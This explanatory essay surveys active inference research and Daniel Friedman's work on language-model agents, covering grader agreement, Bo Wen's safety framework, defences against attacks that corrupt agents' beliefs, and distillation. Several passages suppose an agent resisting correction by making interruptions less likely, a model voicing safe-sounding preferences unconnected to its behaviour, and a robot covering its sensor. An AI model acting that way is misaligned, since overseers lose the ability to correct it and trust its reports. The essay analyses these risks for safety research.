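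Suppose two graders disagree on 30 of 100 yes-or-no questions. Exactly one of them is wrong on each of those 30. If both are wrong on w of the other 70, their errors total 30 + 2w and their scores add up to 170 − 2w. They cannot both score above 85, so a company that reports 90 for each has made a mistake. Scores of 85 and 84 are also impossible, because the sum has to be even.

We can't determine w from the disagreements. It could be anything from 0 to 70, so the two scores could add up to as much as 170 or as little as 30. If the graders agreed on all 100 questions, both might have a perfect score or both might have zero. Reversing every answer from both graders would leave the pattern of agreement unchanged. Agreement therefore isn't evidence of correctness on its own, and two language models trained on much the same text may well make the same mistakes.

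If the two graders are assumed to be equally accurate and to make their errors independently, 30 disagreements in 100 narrow the range of possible accuracies to two values, 82% and 18%. Somebody still has to establish which value is right and that the errors are independent. Corrada accepts this limit and writes that his method can validate logical consistency "but never soundness". It can raise an alarm when a set of grades is impossible, but it cannot certify that a possible set is correct.

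An AI system can also affect the people using it, which makes its influence harder to separate from their own judgement. OrgStream 006.1 featured d20 Governance, a bot for the chat service Discord that uses a language model to alter the messages group members send one another. Its "culture modules" change how people communicate while the group goes on a "quest" and tries out different ways of making decisions. The team planned short interactive demonstrations, but the stream's description includes no findings about how the altered messages affected decisions. The listing for GuestStream 072.1 gives only the title "Open Source AI: The truth is the first casualty in war", a speaker called Austin and a link to Alignment Lab AI.

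### Whether explicit preferences make an agent safer

An overseer who dislikes how pymdp's rat gambles can find the number responsible and change it. Outside the streams, IBM researcher Bo Wen's *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference* (2025) proposes building advanced AI with the same advantage. But Wen does not think numeric arrays can provide it. He argues that in a complex environment, preferences written as numbers are "no more transparent than neural network weights".

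Wen therefore proposes that a language model hold all four parts of the generative model as English sentences. One preference, for example, might be to keep solutions simple while passing every test. Agents would form a hierarchy with human values at the top, passing preferences down and reports of prediction errors up. An error in a low-level agent could not spread without approval from a higher level. Wen has not built the system, but he proposes experiments to test whether agents respond to correction in the middle of a task and whether they keep to their original constraints under pressure to perform.

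When a programmer changes the rat's shock from −3 to −1 in the arrays, the scores of its possible moves change by arithmetic, but an English sentence in a language model's prompt has no guaranteed effect on what the model does. Wen recognises the danger that a model could learn to produce safe-sounding statements unconnected to its behaviour. Before relying on the stated preferences, a developer would have to edit them and measure, across many situations, whether the model's behaviour changed to match.

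Wen also expects an agent that minimises surprise to welcome correction, but this does not follow, because whether it accepts correction depends on what it prefers. A person who might interrupt at any moment is hard to predict, so an agent could reduce its surprise by making interruptions less likely.

Those preferences can be readable and still wrong. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) describes preferences as exponentiated rewards. On that reading, the rat's +2 for cheese means that in the world it prefers, cheese is e², or about 7.4, times as probable as no outcome. A programmer who would have chosen a bad reward can make the same mistake when writing preferences. Preferences over observations can also be satisfied in unintended ways. A cleaning robot that prefers its dust sensor to read zero can clean the floor or cover the sensor, and a reviewer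 could approve that preference without thinking of the second option.

Beren Millidge, a co-author of the original pymdp paper, published a retrospective on active inference in 2024. According to *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents* (Dutta, Ramachandran and Sra, 2026), Millidge holds that active inference differs from the related approach of treating control as inference mainly in how it encodes rewards and goals, though he credits it with giving information and exploration a more prominent place. If he is right, the safety case has to rest on the agent keeping track of what it doesn't know, rather than on its having preferences instead of rewards.

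Dutta and colleagues show how that could help. Their agent keeps explicit beliefs about what the user wants, and it asks a question or consults a tool only when the expected benefit exceeds the penalty for doing so. Suppose an agent is 80% sure which of two folders the user wants deleted, and one question would settle it. Asking has a penalty of 1, and deleting the wrong folder has a penalty of 100. Acting now has an expected penalty of 0.2 × 100 = 20, so the agent should ask. If the programmer mistakenly enters the penalty for a wrong deletion as 1, the expected penalty is only 0.2, which is less than the penalty for asking, so the agent goes ahead without asking. The question would yield the same 0.50 nats of information in both cases, so knowing its own uncertainty does not protect the agent from a wrongly set penalty.

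Dutta and colleagues tested how well seven language models ask questions by having them play a version of Twenty Questions and comparing their play with a calculated optimum. The models kept narrowing down the answer but used more questions than necessary. The newest of them date from 2025. All seven played without tools, whereas a current agent could write a program to find the best question.

In another experiment, a system wrote product descriptions to suit a hidden style. It met the checked requirements in 37.5% of tasks when it could ask up to two well-chosen questions, compared with 4.2% when it asked none, but it used roughly twice as many tokens, the units of text a model processes. The simulated user always answered truthfully. Dutta and colleagues warn that skill at choosing questions could also help someone extract private information, and they recommend limits on sensitive questions.

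Scale remains the other obstacle. By Wen's account, Millidge values active inference for its structured models but thinks they still need work to compete with deep learning. Kandemir's team got its gains in robotics by giving up much of that explicit structure. This favours using explicit preferences for a few consequential decisions rather than throughout the whole agent. A small model could decide when an agent must ask before deleting files or spending money, and PRISM could check that model. The language model would still supply the probabilities, so if it gave a high probability to a wrong guess about the user's wishes, the agent could pass the check and delete the wrong folder.

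In March 2026 the Active Inference Institute announced Mahault Albarracin as a research fellow, with a project called the Active Inference Alignment Coalition, a consortium of several universities. The announcement names the project but doesn't include a research programme. One useful experiment would compare an active inference agent with a reinforcement learning agent whose reward function is just as easy to inspect. Researchers could plant the same mistake in both and see whether reviewers catch it more often in the active inference agent. If they didn't, the benefit would come from publishing an agent's goals, which doesn't require active inference.

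## Friedman's own work with language-model agents, 2023 to 2026

Friedman mostly uses language models as research assistants. In his projects they search the literature, draft proofs and review manuscripts, often on active inference. He has also written about how to keep groups of these assistants from misleading one another.

### Research teams of people and programs

In *Generative Research Teams* (July 2023), Friedman and Smékal proposed that people and programs could share a research group's work by passing documents around. That work could include peer review, funding, publishing and mentorship. A role might go to one professor, a board, an autonomous program or nobody, and the team could reassign it when circumstances changed. Friedman and Smékal hoped that people would contribute intuition and a grasp of context, and that programs would contribute speed and consistency.

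Their worked example has two agents, both built on AutoGPT, an early program that ran a language model in a loop. "Professor Karl" frames the questions and writes the report, and "Research Assistant Joe" searches the web. Karl has no search tool, so it writes its requests in a file called requests.txt. Joe reads that file and puts its findings in another for Karl to use. The task was to write 500 words on active inference with citations, and Karl reported that it had successfully reviewed ten major papers.

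The shared folder works rather like the scent trail in Friedman's ant model. Each agent changes its surroundings, and the other responds. Friedman and Smékal classify the documents as inert "informational entities" that form the boundary between the active members.

They also argue that effective teams of this kind require a framework such as active inference. Yet their code gives Karl and Joe only a language model, a memory, some tools and a job description, and does not use expected free energy. They concede this in the abstract, writing that "tomorrow we will use Active Inference to study GRT". Teams of language-model agents now do a great deal of programming and research without the theory, so "require" was too strong. The theory might still describe such teams well.

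Friedman uses "cognitive security" to mean protecting the way people and programs form beliefs and make decisions, whereas ordinary computer security protects machines and data. The 2023 paper lists information overload, false information and algorithms that amplify human bias as threats. It also expresses the hope that programs can act as safeguards by checking incoming information.

In the 2023 design, this protection consisted of prompts instructing the agents to manage narratives carefully and keep information verifiable. That is weak, because the same language model that reads a misleading web page must also identify it as misleading. Karl had no search tool, so if Joe had copied an invented reference into the shared folder, Karl could not have looked it up.

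### Protecting groups of agents

Friedman published the *Cognitive Integrity Framework* in January 2026 as the theoretical part of a three-part series. It concerns attacks that corrupt what an agent believes, what it is trying to do or whom it trusts, while leaving the software intact. A false belief can spread widely when agents delegate work to other agents.

In the framework's first result, trust shrinks by a constant factor δ each time one agent delegates to another, so d steps multiply the original trust by δ^d. With δ at 0.8, three steps leave 51% of it. An attacker therefore can't gain authority by sending a request through a chain of intermediaries. But the rule discounts claims by distance, which is a poor guide to truth. A correct warning that has passed through five steps keeps only 33% of its weight, less than a false claim from a direct neighbour, which keeps most of its weight.

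A second result is that when defences are layered, their chances of missing an attack multiply. If one detector misses 20% of attacks and another misses 10%, together they miss 2%, provided that their mistakes are independent. If every attack that fools the better detector also fools the other, together they miss 10%. Two detectors built on the same language model could easily come close to 10% because they may make the same mistakes, just as two AI graders can agree on a wrong answer.

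A trade-off between stealth and impact also follows from the framework: an attack that must stay hard to detect can do only limited damage. This is plausible where damage requires unusual behaviour, but less reassuring for an agent that approves payments, since one fraudulent approval may look just like the legitimate ones.

Friedman ranks attackers in five classes, from outsiders to threats that affect the whole system, with the more capable ones harder to detect. He formalises five defences:

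- firewalls that screen incoming messages for manipulation,
- sandboxes that keep unverified beliefs apart from the rest,
- tripwires for suspicious behaviour,
- records of where each piece of information came from,
- Byzantine consensus, a way for a group to reach agreement when some members are faulty.

Classical Byzantine fault-tolerance methods work when fewer than a third of the members are faulty, so a group of ten can tolerate three. Friedman extends the idea to agents that seem to function normally but hold corrupted beliefs. But ten copies of one language model may all pick up the same false belief from one misleading page, and the group would then agree on it.

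Friedman claims that the framework covers all ten security risks on a standard list for AI agents, compiled by the security organisation OWASP. Coverage here means that the framework has a formal description of each threat. He leaves the empirical question of whether the defences stop real attacks to the second part of the series.

### Repositories for agents to read

By 2026 Friedman was relying less on prompts alone and more on software that checks the work. *A template/ approach to Reproducible Generative Research* (Friedman, 2026) describes a repository that holds a project's code, data, tests and manuscript and rebuilds the paper from them. He presented it in InferAnt Stream 018.1, which the Active Inference Institute announced in March 2026.

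A normal run has ten stages. The software deletes old output, sets up the environment, tests the shared code and then the project's own code, runs the analysis, produces a PDF and checks it. A language model on the user's own computer can then review the manuscript and translate the abstract, before the software copies everything to its final location. The tests must exercise at least 90% of the project's code, and the build stops if they fail. A program also counts things like tests and modules and inserts the totals into the text, so nobody has to update them by hand.

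Every directory has one guide for people and another for AI agents. The shared modules also have "skill" files, which describe what a module is for and list which functions to import. An agent can look up a function's name there instead of guessing it.

Friedman calls this an "empirical bet" that structured documentation makes agents work better. His evidence is what he noticed while developing the template with AI assistance. A fairer test would be to give the same agent the same tasks with and without the files and count how often it calls a function that doesn't exist. The advantage may shrink as agents get better at reading source code directly.

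The paper is itself a product of the template, which Friedman offers as proof that the system works. It shows that the pipeline can produce a paper, but the abstract credits the template with fourteen distinctive capabilities, the discussion with eight and the conclusion with eleven. Automatic counts kept the number of tests current, but no check caught the inconsistency in the number of capabilities, which is central to the argument. The language-model review might have caught it, but users can skip that stage.

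In June 2026 Friedman reported a companion paper, "Active Inference Multi-Track Exemplar", which tests the checks as well as the results. According to the Active Inference Institute, it includes 25 negative controls, which are deliberately faulty cases that a working check should reject. The Institute describes the paper's contribution as a discipline for reproducibility and says it presents no new finding about active inference.

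The other streams of early 2026 dealt with teaching and the Institute's archive. In InferAnt Stream 017.1, on 14 February, Friedman presented open-source courses under the title "Of Course I Can". The Active Inference Institute reported that his Active Inference Journal project also streamed a demonstration of a tool that lets people download the Institute's videos, watch or listen to them, and chat about their contents from their own computers. The archive holds hundreds of hours of discussion, so the tool could save newcomers a lot of time. It could also attribute a guest's claim to the host, so anyone quoting its answers should check the recording.

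### Generative models as text

Generalized Notation Notation (GNN) is a plain-text format meant to help researchers compare their work when they have built the same model in different software. Friedman and Smékal describe it as a way to specify a cognitive model without tying it to a particular implementation. For the rat in pymdp's maze, a GNN file could list the hidden states, observations and actions, the size and contents of each array, and which variables affect which.

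Version 1.3.0 of the GNN software can analyse a GNN file, translate it for several packages (including pymdp and RxInfer), and run the result. Language-model agents can now call these functions through skill files and the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools. An agent could write the maze as a GNN file, run it, see that the rat ignores the cue, and correct the preferences.

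It makes sense to have the language model turn a loose description into a precise one and ordinary software calculate what follows from it. A person can read the file in between. If two packages gave different answers from the same file, that would suggest a mistake in translation. The model in the file could still be wrong about the world even if the packages agreed, since both would have started from it.

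The Active Inference Institute explains that Friedman's COGANT, from June 2026, works in the opposite direction. It applies 22 fixed rules to a software repository to produce a description in GNN. Another component then rebuilds a runnable Python package from the description, and COGANT translates that package again to check how well the structure survived.

A successful round trip would show that the translation preserves whatever the rules record, but not that it is useful to describe the original program as an agent with beliefs and preferences. For example, one can label a payroll program's inputs, internal variables and outputs as observations, hidden states and actions. Those labels would be useful if they helped someone predict a bug or explain the program's behaviour better than its ordinary documentation does.

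### Proofs and a survey of the literature

Friedman has also used AI on the theory's mathematics. His "Towards Lean 4 Formalization of the Free Energy Principle" uses AI to sketch theorems for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. The Active Inference Institute describes the aim as a public record of which claims about the principle a machine can check and which remain open.

This is a good use of language models, because a wrong proof from one does no harm if Lean rejects it. If Lean accepts a proof, the theorem follows from its assumptions. The remaining risk is in translating the English claim into Lean. Lean can confirm that variational free energy is never lower than surprise, which takes a few lines of algebra, but it cannot confirm that brains lower variational free energy or that a formal definition of a Markov blanket captures what Friston means by one. Formalisation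 could still help with Friston and Friedman's disagreement over how to divide up a system, because it would force each of them to write down the assumptions his claim needs.

A second project combines Lean with simulation. The Active Inference Institute's *May 2026 Newsletter* (2026) describes Friedman's "Policy Entanglement in Active Inference", which studies several streams of decisions that can depend on one another. Among other quantities, it computes total correlation, which measures how strongly the streams depend on one another. For example, if two robot arms each move left half the time and right half the time, their total correlation is zero when they choose independently and 0.193 nats when they match 80% of the time.

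The Lean proofs concern exact numbers, while the Python simulations use rounded ones. Friedman therefore keeps the two separate and checks that the simulations satisfy one of the identities to within rounding error. This tests the software against the mathematics but leaves open whether any real agent's decisions have this form.

Friedman and Joel Dietz built what they call a "living meta-analysis" of the active inference literature. Their software collects papers and has a language model extract individual assertions from them. It stores each assertion in a machine-readable form called a nanopublication, links the assertions in a graph, and scores hypotheses with weights based on citations. It can update the scores as new papers appear.

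The weights are a concern because citations measure attention as well as quality. If weight rose in proportion to citations, one supportive paper with 200 citations would outweigh ten critical papers with 15 each. Extraction has a subtler problem. When a paper overstates what it cites, as Akgül and colleagues did with the review by Hodson and colleagues, a language model could extract the sentence accurately and still add the overstatement to the evidence. To catch it, the system would have to check the claim against the review. Friedman and Dietz could measure how often this happens by having experts trace a random sample of assertions back to the original findings.

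### Distillation as inference

Friedman's most direct attempt to connect active inference with language-model training is "On-Policy Distillation as Active Inference in Finite Variational Models", from June 2026. Distillation trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". Companies have good reason to want this because, according to Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, smaller models with stronger training often outperform larger general ones in their own field.

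In the usual form of distillation, the student learns from text the teacher wrote. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) points out that the student therefore never encounters its own errors in training. When it makes a mistake in use, it has to continue from a kind of text it hasn't trained on, and the errors compound. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its own probabilities for each possible next token. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

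On-policy distillation provides a narrow version of the feedback loop that Kulveit and colleagues found missing from training, because what the student model learns next depends on what it has just written. But the feedback comes from another model and does not include information about the text's effects on the world.

With q for the student's probabilities and p for the teacher's, the loss at one token is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence:

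L = Σ q(a) ln( q(a) / p(a) )

The sum runs over the possible next tokens, a. Friedman treats the teacher as the generative model and the student as the approximate belief. The loss then equals variational free energy up to a constant:

F = L − ln Z

Z is the evidence and corresponds to p(o) in the earlier formula for F. It does not depend on the student, so any change to the student that lowers L lowers F by the same amount.

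If the teacher gives a token's two options probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the student gives each 0.5, the loss is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.7) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.3) = 0.087 nats. If the evidence is 0.4, −ln Z is 0.916 and F is 1.003. When the student matches the teacher, the loss falls to zero and F falls to 0.916. If the evidence is 1, −ln Z is zero and F equals the loss.

The identity is exact, and it lets researchers carry over what they know about variational inference. One familiar weakness is overconfidence. For example, a teacher might split its probability evenly between two good answers while a student puts 99% on one of them. The reverse divergence is then 0.64 nats, while the forward divergence, which averages over the teacher's probabilities instead of the student's, is 1.61. The reverse divergence therefore penalises the student much less for neglecting a good answer. Jin, Min and colleagues,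 in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, found that this tendency makes students' writing less varied, and that the training signal becomes unstable when the teacher is uncertain. Active inference gets little credit for the prediction, because statisticians already knew this about the reverse divergence.

Friedman's equation also doesn't predict how much a student will improve, or why. It holds whether the teacher's guidance matters a great deal or hardly at all. *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?* attributes much of the gain in reasoning to suppressing unlikely tokens, which requires little meaningful guidance from the teacher. A method based on this finding, which uses no teacher, raised a small model's average score on a mathematics competition by 35 points and finished 17 points ahead of on-policy distillation.

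The identity also covers only half of active inference, because it leaves out expected free energy. This loss does not reward a student for writing something because the teacher's response would be informative. The Active Inference Institute says the paper limits its exact claims to the objects it defines and explicitly bounds its interpretations, which is the right way to present a result of this kind. The identity would become more than a translation if it led to a training method that chose informative contexts and beat ordinary distillation with the same amount of computing.

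### Friedman's public position on AI

In December 2023 Friedman was one of 24 signatories, along with Friston and the biologist Michael Levin, of an open letter on AI risk and policy, *A Natural AI Based on The Science of Computational Physics* (Clippinger, de Vries and colleagues, 2023). The letter said that talk of "existential" threats and superintelligence came from science fiction and lacked scientific support. But it also said that AI had enormous potential for deliberate abuse and negligent use, with harms likely to dwarf those of social media.

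The letter called language models undecipherable black boxes and argued that regulation without a better scientific understanding would probably miss its target. It also opposed special treatment for large technology companies and asked for public workshops with legislators, scientists, businesses and others. Six months earlier, the Institute had submitted joint comments on AI accountability with three other groups to a US government agency.

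In the letter, Clippinger and colleagues predicted that "in the very near future" distributed, biologically grounded systems would run on mobile devices and vastly outperform centralised AI, but three years later the most capable systems are still large models in data centres. They also dismissed existential risk, partly on the grounds that "superintelligence" was ill-defined. But a system can be dangerous without meeting a philosopher's definition of intelligence, if it is able to do harm and some reason or user leads it to do so.

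Friedman signed the letter with 23 other people, so his signature shows that he agrees with its general argument, but perhaps not with every sentence. The letter does not endorse any particular law. Friedman does not appear to have published his own estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe or said whether companies should slow the development of more capable models.

Since then, his statements have mostly been about trust in research. In the June 2026 template paper, he wrote that it was becoming harder to tell human writing from machine-generated text. He called the record connecting a paper to its source code "the epistemic ground on which scientific trust must be rebuilt". His template can add a cryptographic fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. He acknowledges that it has no digital signature, so someone with the source code could imitate the watermark.

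The same paper describes a future agent that would run the whole process, from setting up the software to registering the finished paper, "without any human in the loop". The record would then show which code had produced that paper, but another language model might be the only reader to have judged its argument before publication.

Friedman was also listed as a presenter for the *5th Applied Active Inference Symposium* in November 2025, whose theme was industry. The Active Inference Institute scheduled the sixth for 12 and 13 November 2026. Its June call for presenters does not mention a talk by Friedman.
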